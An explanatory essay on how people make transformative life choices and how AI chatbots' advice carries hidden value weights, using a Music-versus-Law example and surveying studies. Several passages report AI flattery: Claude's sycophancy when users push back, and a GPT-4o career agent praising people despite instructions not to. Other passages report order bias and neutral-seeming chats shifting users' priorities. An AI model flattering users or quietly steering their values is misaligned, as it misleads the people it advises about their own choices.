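Most people become musicians gradually. They take lessons, join a youth orchestra and come to care about things they once found dull. Agnes Callard calls this kind of process *aspiration*. As Ji (2026) explains in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, an aspiring person works towards a value they don't yet fully understand. A student might take a music appreciation class because they suspect they are missing something, though they can't yet say what.

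Aspiration weakens Paul's first premise, because each step teaches the person more about what the next would be like. This works better for careers than for parenthood, since nobody can become a parent gradually. It also doesn't remove the difference between the person's present weighting and the one they would have later. The student in the class regards their present taste as inadequate and wants to improve it, but someone choosing between Music and Law needn't think that caring more about friendship is a failing, so they have no reason to put the musician's weights ahead of their own.

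Edna Ullmann-Margalit called it *opting* when someone knowingly takes a step that will transform them, that they can't undo, and that leaves them in the shadow of the life they gave up. People can also *drift* into a new life through inertia or circumstance. Opting and drifting differ in how a person enters a life, not in how well it goes, so a career someone drifted into may suit them perfectly. The distinction therefore can't determine which career a person should choose, but it implies that when their values can't settle the matter, they owe it to themselves at least to notice that they are choosing.

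### How people make these decisions

Psychologists have only recently begun to directly study decisions that change the person who makes them. In *The transformative potential of decisions*, Hechtlinger, Leuker and Hertwig (2020) proposed that how transformative a decision is depends on how long its effects last, how unsure the person is whether it will leave them better or worse off, and how likely it is to change them.

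In the interview *Shahar Hechtlinger* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development), Hechtlinger describes surveying about 1,000 people in the UK on the big decisions they had made in the previous two years. The most common concerned family, relationships, migration and work. Becoming a parent, philosophers' favourite example, was not especially common, partly because the sample included many older adults. In *An investigation of big life decisions*, Camilleri had 658 people describe their ten biggest past and future decisions, using a taxonomy of 58 types.

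Most people in the UK study had used simple strategies that avoid trade-offs. One is elimination by aspects. Someone choosing a country might first rule out those too far from their family, then those with poor job prospects, until one is left. This resembles setting minimum levels for goods and putting one good ahead of any amount of another. Another strategy is testing the waters, which means taking small steps that are easy to reverse, such as spending a summer with an orchestra before leaving a law firm. Testing the waters suits transformative choices particularly well because it provides information that weighing can't.

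In *How people make the most important decisions in their lives*, Hechtlinger, Hertwig and Schulze (2025) report five studies in the UK, the US, India, Nigeria and Germany. People in all five countries mostly relied on simple strategies. When asked what they would recommend to someone else, most instead favoured strategies that weigh the goods against one another, but the gap between what people did and what they recommended appeared only in the Western countries.

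People who used simple strategies were as satisfied with the outcomes as people who deliberated more. This is some comfort to anyone who finds weighing impossible, but it is weak evidence that weighing is useless, because people chose their own strategies and those with easier decisions may have needed to deliberate less. Satisfaction is also a poor test of a choice that changes the standards a person uses to judge the outcome. Hechtlinger suggests that people may find ways to justify decisions they can't reverse.

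### Whether AI could forecast the new life

The person doesn't know the value of the new experience or the weights they would have afterwards. In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) argues in four steps that an AI system can't supply this information, even if it draws correct conclusions from whatever data exist.

1. **The data don't exist.** Because values have only an interval scale, another person's score of 40 means nothing to you unless two points on their scale match two points on yours, and no such points seem to exist for human values. Verbal ratings such as "liked" are easier to collect, but people may understand them differently. Past choices don't help either, because the people who made them didn't know which option was better for them.
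2. **The forecast wouldn't rest on the person's own values for the new life.** Suppose a system notices how often you watch videos of babies. To predict how much you would value parenthood, it needs a generalisation about people who watch such videos, and that comes from other people. It could use a pattern in your own past instead, but your past contains nothing like parenthood.
3. **The person would still be a stranger to their future self.** They could talk to a "digital twin", an AI model of themselves that has gone through a simulated transformation. But the twin has never had a child. Villiger sees no reason why talking to it should help more than talking to a real parent who used to be much like them.
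4. **A prediction can't determine how much each self should count.** Even a perfect forecast of someone's future values would leave open how much weight to give them against the present ones, which is a normative question.

Register, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful. In *Digital Life Models and Transformative Choices*, they propose a system, not yet built, with three parts. The first is an AI model of the person's beliefs, values and personality. The second is a model of their circumstances and of how lives like theirs tend to go. The third runs the two models together, perhaps hundreds of times, letting simulated events change the simulated person. The user would see a few groups of possible lives, with rough probabilities and an account of each in the voice of the self who lived it.

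Register and colleagues claim that this would improve on existing advice in three ways. The model would make forecasts for a particular person, rather than describe the average new parent as statistics do. A story that draws on the user's own memories could help them imagine the life from within, rather than hear it described from the outside in other people's testimony. And a vivid account of their future values could help them judge whether those values would develop who they are now or break with it. Someone thinking of joining a cult, for example, may correctly predict that they would be happy there and still reject the values that would make them happy.

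To show that such a system might be feasible, they cite a study in which AI simulations built from interviews reproduced people's survey answers with 85% accuracy, and another in which machine learning predicted people's hypothetical treatment preferences better than most human surrogates did. Researchers have also begun to build talking avatars of people's possible future selves, as Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*.

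Register and colleagues concede that small events can send a life in unpredictable directions, and that people may conform to a forecast or rebel against it. They also concede that relationships are especially hard to predict because the outcome depends on two people, and that a polished story could make a bad forecast more persuasive. They suggest starting with careers and education, where the data are better and the risks smaller. Ji raises the related worry that a precise probability can make a future look more settled than it is.

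The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Register and colleagues claim only that a forecast could help people choose more rationally, while Villiger denies that it could make the choice rational when the person's values don't already settle it. Pettigrew's reply to Paul seems right on the second step of Villiger's argument. A forecast based on people like you can still be a forecast of *your* values, and its accuracy is what matters.

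There is little evidence yet that a model of a person can predict what they will care about after an experience they haven't had. Reproducing answers that people can already give is a different task. A better test would be to build models of people before they have children or change careers, then compare the models' forecasts with what those people say years later. Even then, it would be hard to check *how much* better or worse their lives had become by their own standards, because there is no common scale for comparing their lives before and after.

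Villiger's fourth step is the hardest to answer, and digital life models are not designed to do so. The person in the earlier example could learn from an accurate model exactly how a career in music would change their weights, but would still have to decide which weights to use.

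## Which weights AI advice already carries

When someone asks a chatbot whether to choose Music or Law, it usually answers without simulating their future self. If it recommends Law, the advice fits some weightings of the goods and conflicts with others. With a weight of 0.2 on pleasure, Law scores higher only if achievement's weight is below 0.325. The chatbot may not mention weights, and perhaps nobody chose any. But unless it picked arbitrarily between careers on a par, a person who follows its advice has accepted a limit on how much achievement counts.

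Many people ask for this kind of advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analyses about 639,000 conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from March and April 2026, each with a different user. In about 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health made up 27% of these requests, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Only 22% of the people mentioned seeking help elsewhere, though others may have done so without saying. "Practical guidance" is also the biggest use of ChatGPT, according to Marketplace's *What are people using AI chatbots for* (2025), but that category includes everyday requests, such as for a workout. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* gives the figure in its title.

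### Where unstated weights come from

Companies train chatbots partly on human ratings. Raters compare two replies to the same message, a program learns to predict which one they prefer, and the chatbot is then trained to give replies that the program scores highly. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a reply that recommends Music and 40% prefer one that recommends Law. If the ratings include nothing about what each rater cares about, the program learns only that more people like the Music reply. A chatbot trained hard enough to score well would then recommend Music to almost everyone, including people who share the minority's priorities. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, warn that this kind of training may pass on the raters' values, and that the text a model learns from can also carry social biases.

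Companies also write documents that describe how a chatbot should behave, and Anthropic explains how it used one in training for relationship advice. Claude writes two replies to an invented dilemma, and a second copy of Claude grades how well they follow the document, called a "constitution". Anthropic wants frank advice that serves a person's long-term wellbeing, even when they would rather hear something else. That priority is reasonable, but it is still a weighting that the person asking may not know about. If two principles in the document conflict and it doesn't rank them, the grader has to weigh them itself.

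An adviser can also influence the weights without recommending anything, through which considerations it raises and in what order. In research described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, AI financial advice mentioned liquidity (ready access to money) in 83% of responses, although only 6% of users had brought it up. University of Bath's *Why mental health advice often adds to your to-do list* (2025) describes a similar tilt in mental health advice, where both people and chatbots are far more likely to suggest doing more than to suggest cutting back. A reminder about liquidity may be just what someone needs, but it also gives weight to something they hadn't asked about.

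In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether a supposedly neutral conversation with an AI can shift people's priorities. They asked 200 American adults to write advice to strangers on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner likes the current one. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers had told the models to help people think without recommending an action or promoting any values. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

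After talking to a chatbot, people put more weight than the readers did on personal goals, especially achievement and power, relative to security, tradition and care for others. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. It had almost vanished by the next dilemma, and people's ratings of the chatbot didn't predict how far they shifted.

The cause of the shift is less clear, because talking a dilemma through with a friend might have the same effect, and the experiment doesn't separate the order of the considerations from the conversation as a whole. The researchers also didn't record which option each person's advice favoured, so the shift may not have changed anyone's recommendation. But a short-lived shift could matter to someone who accepts a job offer straight after the conversation.

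### Working out an exchange rate from answers

An outsider can estimate a chatbot's weights without knowing anything about its training. The simplest method is to change one good at a time. Suppose a chatbot recommends Law over Music. The outsider lowers Law's friendship score in small steps until the recommendation switches, then restores that score and does the same with achievement. If the switch comes after a drop of 1.1 points in friendship or 2.4 points in achievement, a point of friendship counts about 2.2 times as much as a point of achievement in the chatbot's recommendations. Weights of 0.55 for friendship, 0.25 for achievement and 0.2 for the third good would produce this pattern.

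Real answers are noisier, so researchers usually vary several goods at random across many pairs of options. They estimate how much each good changes the chance that the chatbot picks an option, then divide one effect by another, much as they do to get exchange rates from life satisfaction surveys. If an extra point of friendship raises that chance by 6 percentage points and an extra point of achievement by 9, a point of friendship is worth two-thirds of a point of achievement. If a fifth of the answers were random, both effects would shrink by a fifth and the ratio would stay the same.

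The result describes a pattern in the answers. It doesn't show that the model stores a set of weights for different goods, and it may not hold for questions unlike those in the test.

### GPT-5.4 and the life stories

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) applied this method to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, a working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research. They started with 28 fictional life stories, each a few paragraphs long, covering a person's work, family, friendships, hobbies and death. Within the stories they randomly varied five things:

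- age at death, from 60 to 90
- household income, from two-thirds to four-thirds of a typical figure for the occupation
- year of birth
- whether a sentence mentioned hardship at work
- whether a sentence mentioned good health before any final illness

American adults read pairs of stories and answered the question "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" The main analysis uses 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to resemble the adult population. The researchers told GPT-5.4 that it was an adult American and gave it the same pairs, once requiring an immediate single-letter answer and once letting it reason first. The human results were unpublished at the time, so GPT-5.4 could not have learned them from its training text.

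| | Other people | GPT-5.4, immediate answer | GPT-5.4, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a given person's choice | 61% | 66% | 68% |
| Same choice when asked again | 74% | 92% | 94% |
| Value of a longer life, compared with people's | | 44% higher | 126% higher |
| Weight on hardship at work, compared with people's | | 32% lower | 75% higher |

GPT-5.4 therefore predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, partly because people are inconsistent. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people answer as if at random 30% of the time. Without that noise, an average of 80% of people would prefer the same story in a pair. GPT-5.4 picked the majority's preference in an estimated 86% of pairs when it answered immediately and 92% when it reasoned, though both estimates have a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

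GPT-5.4 also came close to people's valuations of whole stories, each with its own mixture of family, work and community. When people valued one story above another by a given share of income, the gap was about the same in GPT-5.4's immediate answers and 1.28 times as large in its reasoned ones.

The differences are larger for single attributes. Suppose people would give up 10% of their income for a certain gain in lifespan. GPT-5.4's immediate answers imply giving up about 14% for it, and its reasoned answers about 21%. Of the four gaps in the table, only the longevity gap after reasoning is clearly too large to be chance. Reasoning made GPT-5.4 better at predicting choices but worse at matching people's exchange rates, perhaps because reasoning draws attention to whatever stands out in a story. The estimates for good health and year of birth were too imprecise to compare.

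Older and smaller OpenAI models traded income for lifespan at very different rates. For the same gain in lifespan, GPT-4o mini's choices imply giving up only about 3% of income. A person who switched models could therefore get advice based on a different rate without being able to tell from the replies.

### The average person and the person asking

An adviser that matched the average person perfectly could still be wrong for many of the people who asked it, just as average satisfaction coefficients can rank Law first for people whose own coefficients rank Music higher. In the life-stories study, even with the noise removed, on average one person in five preferred the story that the majority rejected.

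Abdel Haq and colleagues tried to close this gap by giving GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and then adding the person's answers to eight questions on attitudes to matters such as risk, money and a long life. With all this information, the correlation between GPT-5.4's choices and people's rose from 0.33 to 0.36 for immediate answers and fell from 0.36 to 0.33 for reasoned ones. The information changed many of GPT-5.4's choices, but the new choices matched the respondents' no better overall.

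Knowing a few facts about a user doesn't necessarily help a chatbot give advice that fits them better, though it could. Rating the importance of a long life from 0 to 10 leaves out how many years are at stake, a weakness that swing weighting was designed to avoid. A user's description of trade-offs they had actually made would be better evidence.

Models may also understate how much people differ. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) found that six models reproduced how the spread of life satisfaction changes with income but made the spread much too narrow.

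Another limitation of the life-stories study is that GPT-5.4 was playing an American choosing a life. It might use other weights when a user asks for advice.

### Growth against connection

Chen and colleagues came closer to real requests for advice by using 5,728 two-option dilemmas posted on four Reddit forums about careers, friendship and advice for men and women. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, and the researchers grouped these values into four families. They then asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash to choose an option in each dilemma.

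When options competed, all three models chose those based on "Benevolence & Connection" least often, and favoured "Exploration & Growth" over them. Growth did better on the careers forum than on the women's forum, where security did better. If the pattern carries over to Music and Law, a chatbot might undervalue Law's lead on friendship.

But these results are win rates, and measuring an exchange rate would require holding fixed how much of each good is at stake. People who write to a forum about a friendship are often describing one that has gone wrong, so a model that tells them to move on may still give friendship plenty of weight. The study also has no human answers to compare with the models', so it can't show that the models favour growth more than people would.

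Tests like this cover only some of the decisions people face. Two models sorted 200 everyday dilemmas for *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), and they agreed on which opposing values were in conflict in only 39. Most of the dilemmas didn't set opposite values against each other.

### One set of principles, different answers

If written principles fixed the weights, models trained on the same document should make the same trade-offs. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested this with more than 300,000 invented requests that each set two values against each other. They scored twelve models' replies from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it). Most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests.

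Some of the priorities differed by company. Claude models tended to prioritize ethical responsibility, Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to prioritize emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok 4 tended to prioritize efficiency. The pattern was more mixed for "personal growth and wellbeing", the category closest to career advice.

The same published OpenAI document applied to five of the models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini). The researchers took 1,000 requests on which these five disagreed sharply and had three models (Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 itself) judge whether the replies complied with the document. In 18% of cases all five replies passed, so the document allowed very different trade-offs. In 5% all five failed, compared with 1% for requests chosen at random, and the researchers traced some of these failures to contradictory principles. The judges often disagreed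 about what the document required.

The requests were designed to be difficult, and many concerned dangerous or sensitive subjects, so the rates are little evidence of how often models would disagree over a job offer. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may favor different values. The more lasting lesson is that users can't tell from a published list of principles how a chatbot will weigh them.

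### Reversed order and pushback

A weighting should give the same answer whichever option comes first. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the two options, about 92.5% of the models' choices stayed the same. But in many of those dilemmas one option may have been well ahead, which would make the order unlikely to change the choice.

In a preliminary check with GPT-4o, Abdel Haq and colleagues found that swapping the order of two stories changed the model's stated probability of choosing one of them by about 11 percentage points when it was at least 80% certain, and by about 28 when it was less than 60% certain. So order matters most when the options are nearly balanced, which is also when a person is most likely to ask for advice. Labelling the stories X and Y instead of A and B increased the bias towards one position. When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, it favoured the second story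 about five times as strongly as people favoured the first. With reasoning, it leaned towards the first story, as people did.

Pushback from the user can change an answer too. Anthropic used an automatic grader to look for *sycophancy*, or excessive agreement, in Claude's personal advice. It found sycophancy in 18% of conversations in which people challenged Claude, compared with 9% of the others, and in 25% of conversations about relationships. In later tests that continued earlier sycophantic conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Advice should change when an objection gives useful information about the person's own weights. But if it changes only because the person insisted, their original weighting will seem to have been confirmed by someone else.

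### Meeting one's future self

An experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues shows how presentation can affect a real pending decision. The participants were 192 Americans aged 18 to 28, each undecided between two options in their own lives, most often about education, work or moving. The researchers made talking avatars that looked like the participant 30 years older and spoke in a copy of their voice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the life story and conversation. Each avatar described a future in which its option had turned out well.

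The researchers randomly assigned people to meet the self who had chosen option A, the self who had chosen option B, both, or both plus a third self who had taken a path suggested by the system. For someone torn between medicine and engineering, the third self might be a professor of bioengineering. A control group thought about the decision in their usual way.

| Avatars | Change in preferred option | With avatars | Control group |
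|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Moved to A | 18.4% | 8.1% |
| B only | Moved to B | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| A and B | Moved to A or B | 34.2% | 10.8% |
| A, B and a new option | Chose a new option | 20.0% | 2.7% |

Of these findings, the pull of a single avatar has the weakest support. Each group had fewer than 40 people, the first row compares seven people with three, and neither one-sided effect was statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.068 and 0.054). The paper also gives the control group's rate of moving to B as 5.3% in one place and 2.7% in another, a difference of one person. Hearing only about the good version of one future plausibly draws people towards it, but this trial provides little evidence of how strongly.

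The effects of showing both options and of adding a third option were statistically significant. About a third of the people shown both changed their minds, some in each direction, which might mean that they had learned something or that two appealing stories had unsettled them. People in the control group could move on whenever they liked, while everyone else talked for at least seven minutes, so some of the difference may come from spending longer on the decision.

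Nobody offered the control group a new option, so the last row partly shows that people sometimes accept a suggestion. Suggesting an option can be valuable, because the best career may be one the person hadn't considered. It also gives a lot of influence to the adviser, who chooses which mixture of goods the person sees next.

### From answers to lives

The future-selves trial measured participants' intentions just after the conversation, not what they later did. Participants' sense of inner conflict and of control over their lives changed no more with avatars than without. The tests of GPT-5.4 and the other models measured only the models' answers.

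*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial with a longer follow-up. It studied 2,302 people in the UK, some of whom discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Of these, 75% later said they had followed its advice. The figure was still 60% for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. But the paper's summary reports that the advice had no significant long-term effect on well-being compared with casual conversations.

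People act on this advice, or at least say they do, so its hidden weights matter. The trial doesn't show whether those weights suited the people who followed the advice. Advice with badly chosen weights could leave average well-being unchanged by helping some people and harming others. Sensible advice could also leave it unchanged if the problems were too small to affect a whole life.

Using a chatbot may also affect the goods directly, whatever it recommends. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 625 regular ChatGPT users, in which a browser extension blocked AI assistants for those told to abstain. Abstaining made people less lonely and more sociable. The experiment tested the use of AI assistants in general, so it can't show that their advice undervalues friendship. But even a chatbot that gave friendship the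 right weight in every answer could leave someone with less of it if they talked to the chatbot instead of to a friend.

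## How an AI adviser can show a trade-off and leave its weights open

A good adviser would treat a hard choice between Music and Law differently from a tie, but some philosophers doubt that current AI systems can tell the two apart. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, calls this difficulty the *Identification Problem* and attributes it to engineers building the systems to optimise.

A system with several objectives usually either combines them into a single score, as the planning software in a self-driving car does with safety, comfort and progress, or lists the *Pareto-optimal* options. An option is Pareto-optimal if no alternative does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one.

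A single score can't represent incommensurable careers because it always produces a complete ordering. The Pareto-optimal list, on the other hand, includes too many careers. Teaching is on the list because no other career offers as much pleasure. But if pleasure has a weight of 0.2, Teaching scores lower than Music however the person divides the remaining weight between friendship and achievement. The list can also include two equally good options, so it can't distinguish ties from hard choices.

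Wang's tentative solution uses the model of permissible weights. The system would contain several *reward models*, formulas that score the options with slightly different weights, and would prefer an option only if all of them agreed. Suppose five models give achievement weights of 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45. The first two score Law above Music and the other three do the opposite, so the system reports a hard choice. Raising Law's pleasure score by half a point changes none of these rankings, which marks a hard choice under the small-improvement test. All five models rank Music above Teaching, so the system prefers Music to Teaching.

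Wang doesn't test whether this design is practical. One difficulty is that whoever picks the models can decide the result. In the example, removing the first two leaves only models that favour Music. Wang says the design assumes that no single weighting is correct, but neither disagreement among the models nor a range of weights can confirm that. Still, the design suggests that the Identification Problem affects systems with one fixed objective, not machines in general.

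Wang thinks a second difficulty, the *Resolution Problem*, would remain. Resolving a hard choice means forming a preference by deliberating, which may mean revising one's own priorities. A system could pick at random or fall back on one of its reward models, but that would end the choice without resolving it. Existing systems that revise their objectives do so within limits that people set, and Wang is unsure whether loosening those limits would be worth the risk.

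### Asking for human input

In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) had used Chang's account of parity to reach a stronger conclusion, that AI can't resolve hard choices and shouldn't try. Goodman argued that machine learning needs an objective that reduces everything to one number, that no such number can represent options on a par, and that resolving a hard choice takes a commitment only a person can make.

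In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that machines should recognise hard choices and bring in a person. Chang would let a machine toss a coin if it was merely uncertain or if the options were incomparable, but not if the options were on a par.

*The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes Chang's one-year project to build simplified versions of such systems. In recruitment, the system would flag a hard choice between candidates and prompt the hiring committee to say which values matter most. The team is also prototyping an app for personal choices, which would assess whether a choice is hard, take the user through the values at stake and prompt them to say what they could commit to.

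Chang thinks a system can't spare someone the need to commit by predicting the commitment, according to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, because the reason to choose an option comes from actually committing to it. In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang*, she compares relying on AI with letting well-meaning parents choose your career and spouse. Even if none of the choices were bad, you would become the person your parents wanted. The comparison works well against a system that decides for people, but less well against one that recommends, since someone can hear a recommendation and then commit to it.

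Wang objects that Goodman discusses only two kinds of machine learning and wrote before ChatGPT existed, and that Chang doesn't specify which kind of AI the argument covers. Wang adds that neither explains why machines must recognise hard choices when people have long relied on ordinary software that can't. Waiting for a person isn't always sensible either, Wang argues, since a self-driving car that handed over every hard choice would be dangerous. Wang also objects that Chang defines hard choices in terms of responding to reasons, which no current machine does, and that neither author offers a constructive proposal. The Parity Model project partly answers the last objection, and the one about waiting hardly matters for careers, where people can take weeks to decide.

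Wang also doubts that the argument about optimising applies directly to language models. A chatbot that compares Lisbon with Barcelona for someone's holiday is predicting text, not choosing between the cities or pursuing good seafood, and it can easily produce a reply that calls the choice hard and explains why. Wang suspects it would be unreliable about which choices are hard, because data on people's choices rarely show whether they had a preference, were indifferent or picked arbitrarily. But an adviser doesn't need to find a choice hard itself, so long as it tells the person what the choice depends on.

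Some models have failed at this simpler task. Hosseini, Khanna and Xiyuan Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. When neither bundle was better item by item, the ranking didn't settle which one the person would prefer. The models nearly always chose the bundle with the top-ranked item, even when it held only that item and the other held 20, and they seldom mentioned any assumption. An adviser with the same habit would recommend Music to anyone who listed achievement first. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may do better.

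Laitinen and Sahlgren (2022) see less of an obstacle. In *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, they argue that options that seem too different to compare can usually be compared once someone names a covering consideration, so they need not leave a robot unable to choose. They think parity would still complicate training, because a system would have to learn how pairs of careers compare, not just how to score each one.

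*Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, an online post about training models on human ratings, recommends asking raters which of two replies would benefit humanity more, instead of scoring each value separately and combining the scores. Raters can make this overall judgement even if helpfulness and harmfulness have no common unit. This may be a good way to train a model, but it assumes that "better", "worse" and "equal" are the only possible answers. It also leaves the raters' weights unstated, so a person seeking advice can't inspect them.

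### A procedure for advice

The following procedure is a synthesis of methods from decision analysis, medicine and philosophy. It doesn't require the adviser to know whether parity exists.

1. Agree on the question. Someone who asks which career is better may mean better for them, for their family or for the world.
2. Separate forecasts from value judgements. An adviser may know more than the person about how many friends young lawyers keep, but not about how much friendship should count.
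3. Propose a list of goods and let the person add, remove or merge items.
4. Show the scores with ranges. If achievement in Music could be anywhere from 6 to 9, a bare 9 is misleading.
5. Test several aggregation rules and weights, using trade-offs the person has said they would accept.
6. Report the *break-even point*, the weight at which the better option changes.
7. If the comparison is still unsettled, name the likeliest reason.
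8. Leave the decision with the person, including whether to ask for a recommendation.

The third step needs some prompting from the adviser, because people overestimate how much they have already considered. *Reflection Before Action* (Tarvirdians and Chandrasegaran, 2025) found that people thought their unaided reflections on a decision were broader and deeper than a coding scheme showed. But a language model's list of criteria needs correcting too. *CritLens* (2026) treats such a list as a starting point and helps users find gaps and delete invented items.

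In the fifth step, the person should be able to answer "I'm torn". Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, simulated people who had to pick one of two options even when their priorities conflicted. If they fell back on their most important priority, a program that learned from their answers overweighted that priority by an average of 0.13, on a scale where all the weights add up to 1. The program's choices were still nearly as good as possible on average, but its worst mistakes were large. In further simulations, letting people report indecision helped the program learn their weights from fewer questions.

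The break-even point is the weight on achievement at which Music and Law score equally. Choosing Music over Law gains 5 points of achievement and loses 3 of friendship and 1 of pleasure. Let a be achievement's weight, with pleasure's fixed at 0.2 and friendship's at 0.8 − a. The gain is worth 5a, and the loss is worth 3(0.8 − a) + 0.2 = 2.6 − 3a. These are equal when 8a = 2.6, so Music scores higher if a exceeds 0.325. At that weight, a point of friendship is worth about one and a half points of achievement, a ratio that is easier to think about than the weight itself.

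| Assumptions | Music wins if achievement's weight exceeds |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, scores as given | 0.325 |
| Weighted sum of square roots | 0.36 |
| Weighted product | 0.40 |
| Weighted sum, Law's friendship 5 instead of 6 | 0.26 |
| Weighted sum, Music's achievement 6 instead of 9 | 0.52 |

For someone whose weight on achievement lies between 0.25 and 0.45, the first four rows leave the choice open, but the last settles it in favour of Law. In this case, a better forecast of success in music would help more than a better choice of formula.

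### A sample reply

Suppose the person has agreed to the scores and given that range of weights. The adviser might reply:

> Music would probably give you much more achievement than law, but less friendship and slightly less pleasure. On the scores we agreed, law is better for you if a point of friendship is worth more than about one and a half points of achievement, and music is better if it is worth less. Your answers put a point of friendship between about three-quarters of a point of achievement and just over two, so they don't settle the choice yet. The least certain forecast is the 9 for achievement in music. If it turned out to be 6, law would be better on every weighting you said you could accept. Talking to a few musicians ten years into their careers might help more than thinking harder about your priorities. If the 9 still looks right after that, you could reasonably choose either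 career. I can also give you a recommendation now, along with the weights behind it.

The reply leaves out the square roots and the third decimal place, which the person can ask about. It gives missing information as the first explanation because the person can do something about it. It doesn't say that the careers are on a par, since philosophers still disagree about what would show that.

### How the advice can fail

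An adviser that has learned to present both sides may do so even when one option is plainly worse. If someone is choosing between Music and Teaching and gives pleasure a weight of 0.2, "it depends what you value" is false balance, because no weights they could give friendship and achievement would favour Teaching. A sign of false balance is that the adviser can't name a weighting the person accepts on which the worse option wins. Encouraging models to admit uncertainty can make this problem worse. When Hosseini and colleagues offered "not enough information" as a possible answer to one type of question, Gemini 2.5 Pro got better at spotting questions that had no answer, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 also began to choose it for questions that had an answer.

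Too much detail can hide a trade-off as effectively as too little. Someone who receives six tables may read only the last line. If they can't say afterwards which trade-off decided the result, the adviser should have given them less detail.

The order of the options can also steer people. A reply that opens with the friends a musician might lose makes friendship the standard for everything after it. Reversing the options reveals this effect if the verdict changes or different goods get most of the space.

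Flattery is harder for the person to notice, because it feels like being understood. Suppose two people give the same scores and trade-offs, but one hopes to hear "Music" and the other "Law". If the adviser tells each of them what they hoped to hear, it has adjusted the weights to please them.

Telling a model not to flatter may not be enough. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, examined 17,930 turns of conversation between a GPT-4o agent and 185 people reflecting on their careers. The agent had instructions not to flatter people and to challenge them gently, but it praised them in half of its turns and almost never challenged them. It did keep to rules that are easy to check, such as a limit on reply length. "State the break-even point" is therefore probably a more useful instruction than "be balanced", because it is easier to check.

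An adviser can also use neutrality to avoid answering. If someone has understood the trade-off and asks for a verdict, the adviser shouldn't respond with another question about their values. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher argues that it is sometimes welcome when machines leave nobody fully responsible for a decision. Few career choices are tragic, but a person who has agonised over one for months may reasonably want some relief.

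### When to give a plain recommendation

A plain recommendation is right when one option is better under every weighting the person accepts and every forecast they find believable. It also makes sense for small or easily reversed choices, such as which evening class to try, where a long explanation would be more trouble than a mistake. Otherwise the adviser should show the trade-off first and recommend an option if the person asks.

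An adviser can disclose its weights in one sentence, such as "Law, assuming that a point of friendship is worth about two points of achievement to you." It should also say where the figure came from. The figure might come from the person's own answers, a population average or a developer's default, and only the person's own answers are evidence of what this person cares about.

If the person's weights leave the choice open, no formula can settle it neutrally. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) describes two methods for scheduling clinic appointments when the weights vary. One uses the average weights, and the other picks the schedule with the best worst-case result across the range. In the career example, the average weight on achievement is 0.35. At that weight Music scores 5.3 and Law 5.1, so the first method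 picks Music. But Music's lowest score in the range is 4.7 and Law's is 4.9, so the second method picks Law. An adviser that used either method without saying so would be making the decision for the person.

The adviser could instead pick a career arbitrarily and say that the pick was arbitrary. Wang thinks arbitrary picks are fine for holidays but often unfitting for weightier choices, and Chang would object to them in either case. The person can still ask for an arbitrary pick, much as Levitt's participants asked a website to toss a coin.

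### Checks on the adviser

McCay, whose article *Apples and oranges* (2025) discusses incommensurability in AI, suggests a kind of Turing test for how models handle it. Developers and users can already run some simpler checks, each of which changes one feature of the request and compares the reply with what the arithmetic requires. The checks below start from the original scores, with pleasure's weight at 0.2 and achievement's weight ranging from 0.25 to 0.45.

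| Change to the request | What a sound adviser does |
|---|---|
| Describe Law before Music, then Music before Law | Reports the same break-even point both times |
| Raise Law's pleasure score from 5 to 5.5 | Moves the break-even point from 0.325 to about 0.34 and still leaves the choice open |
| Set achievement's weight at 0.25, then at 0.45 | Recommends Law, then Music |
| Replace Law with Teaching | Recommends Music outright |
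| Say that the person is leaning towards Law, then towards Music | Reports the same break-even point both times |

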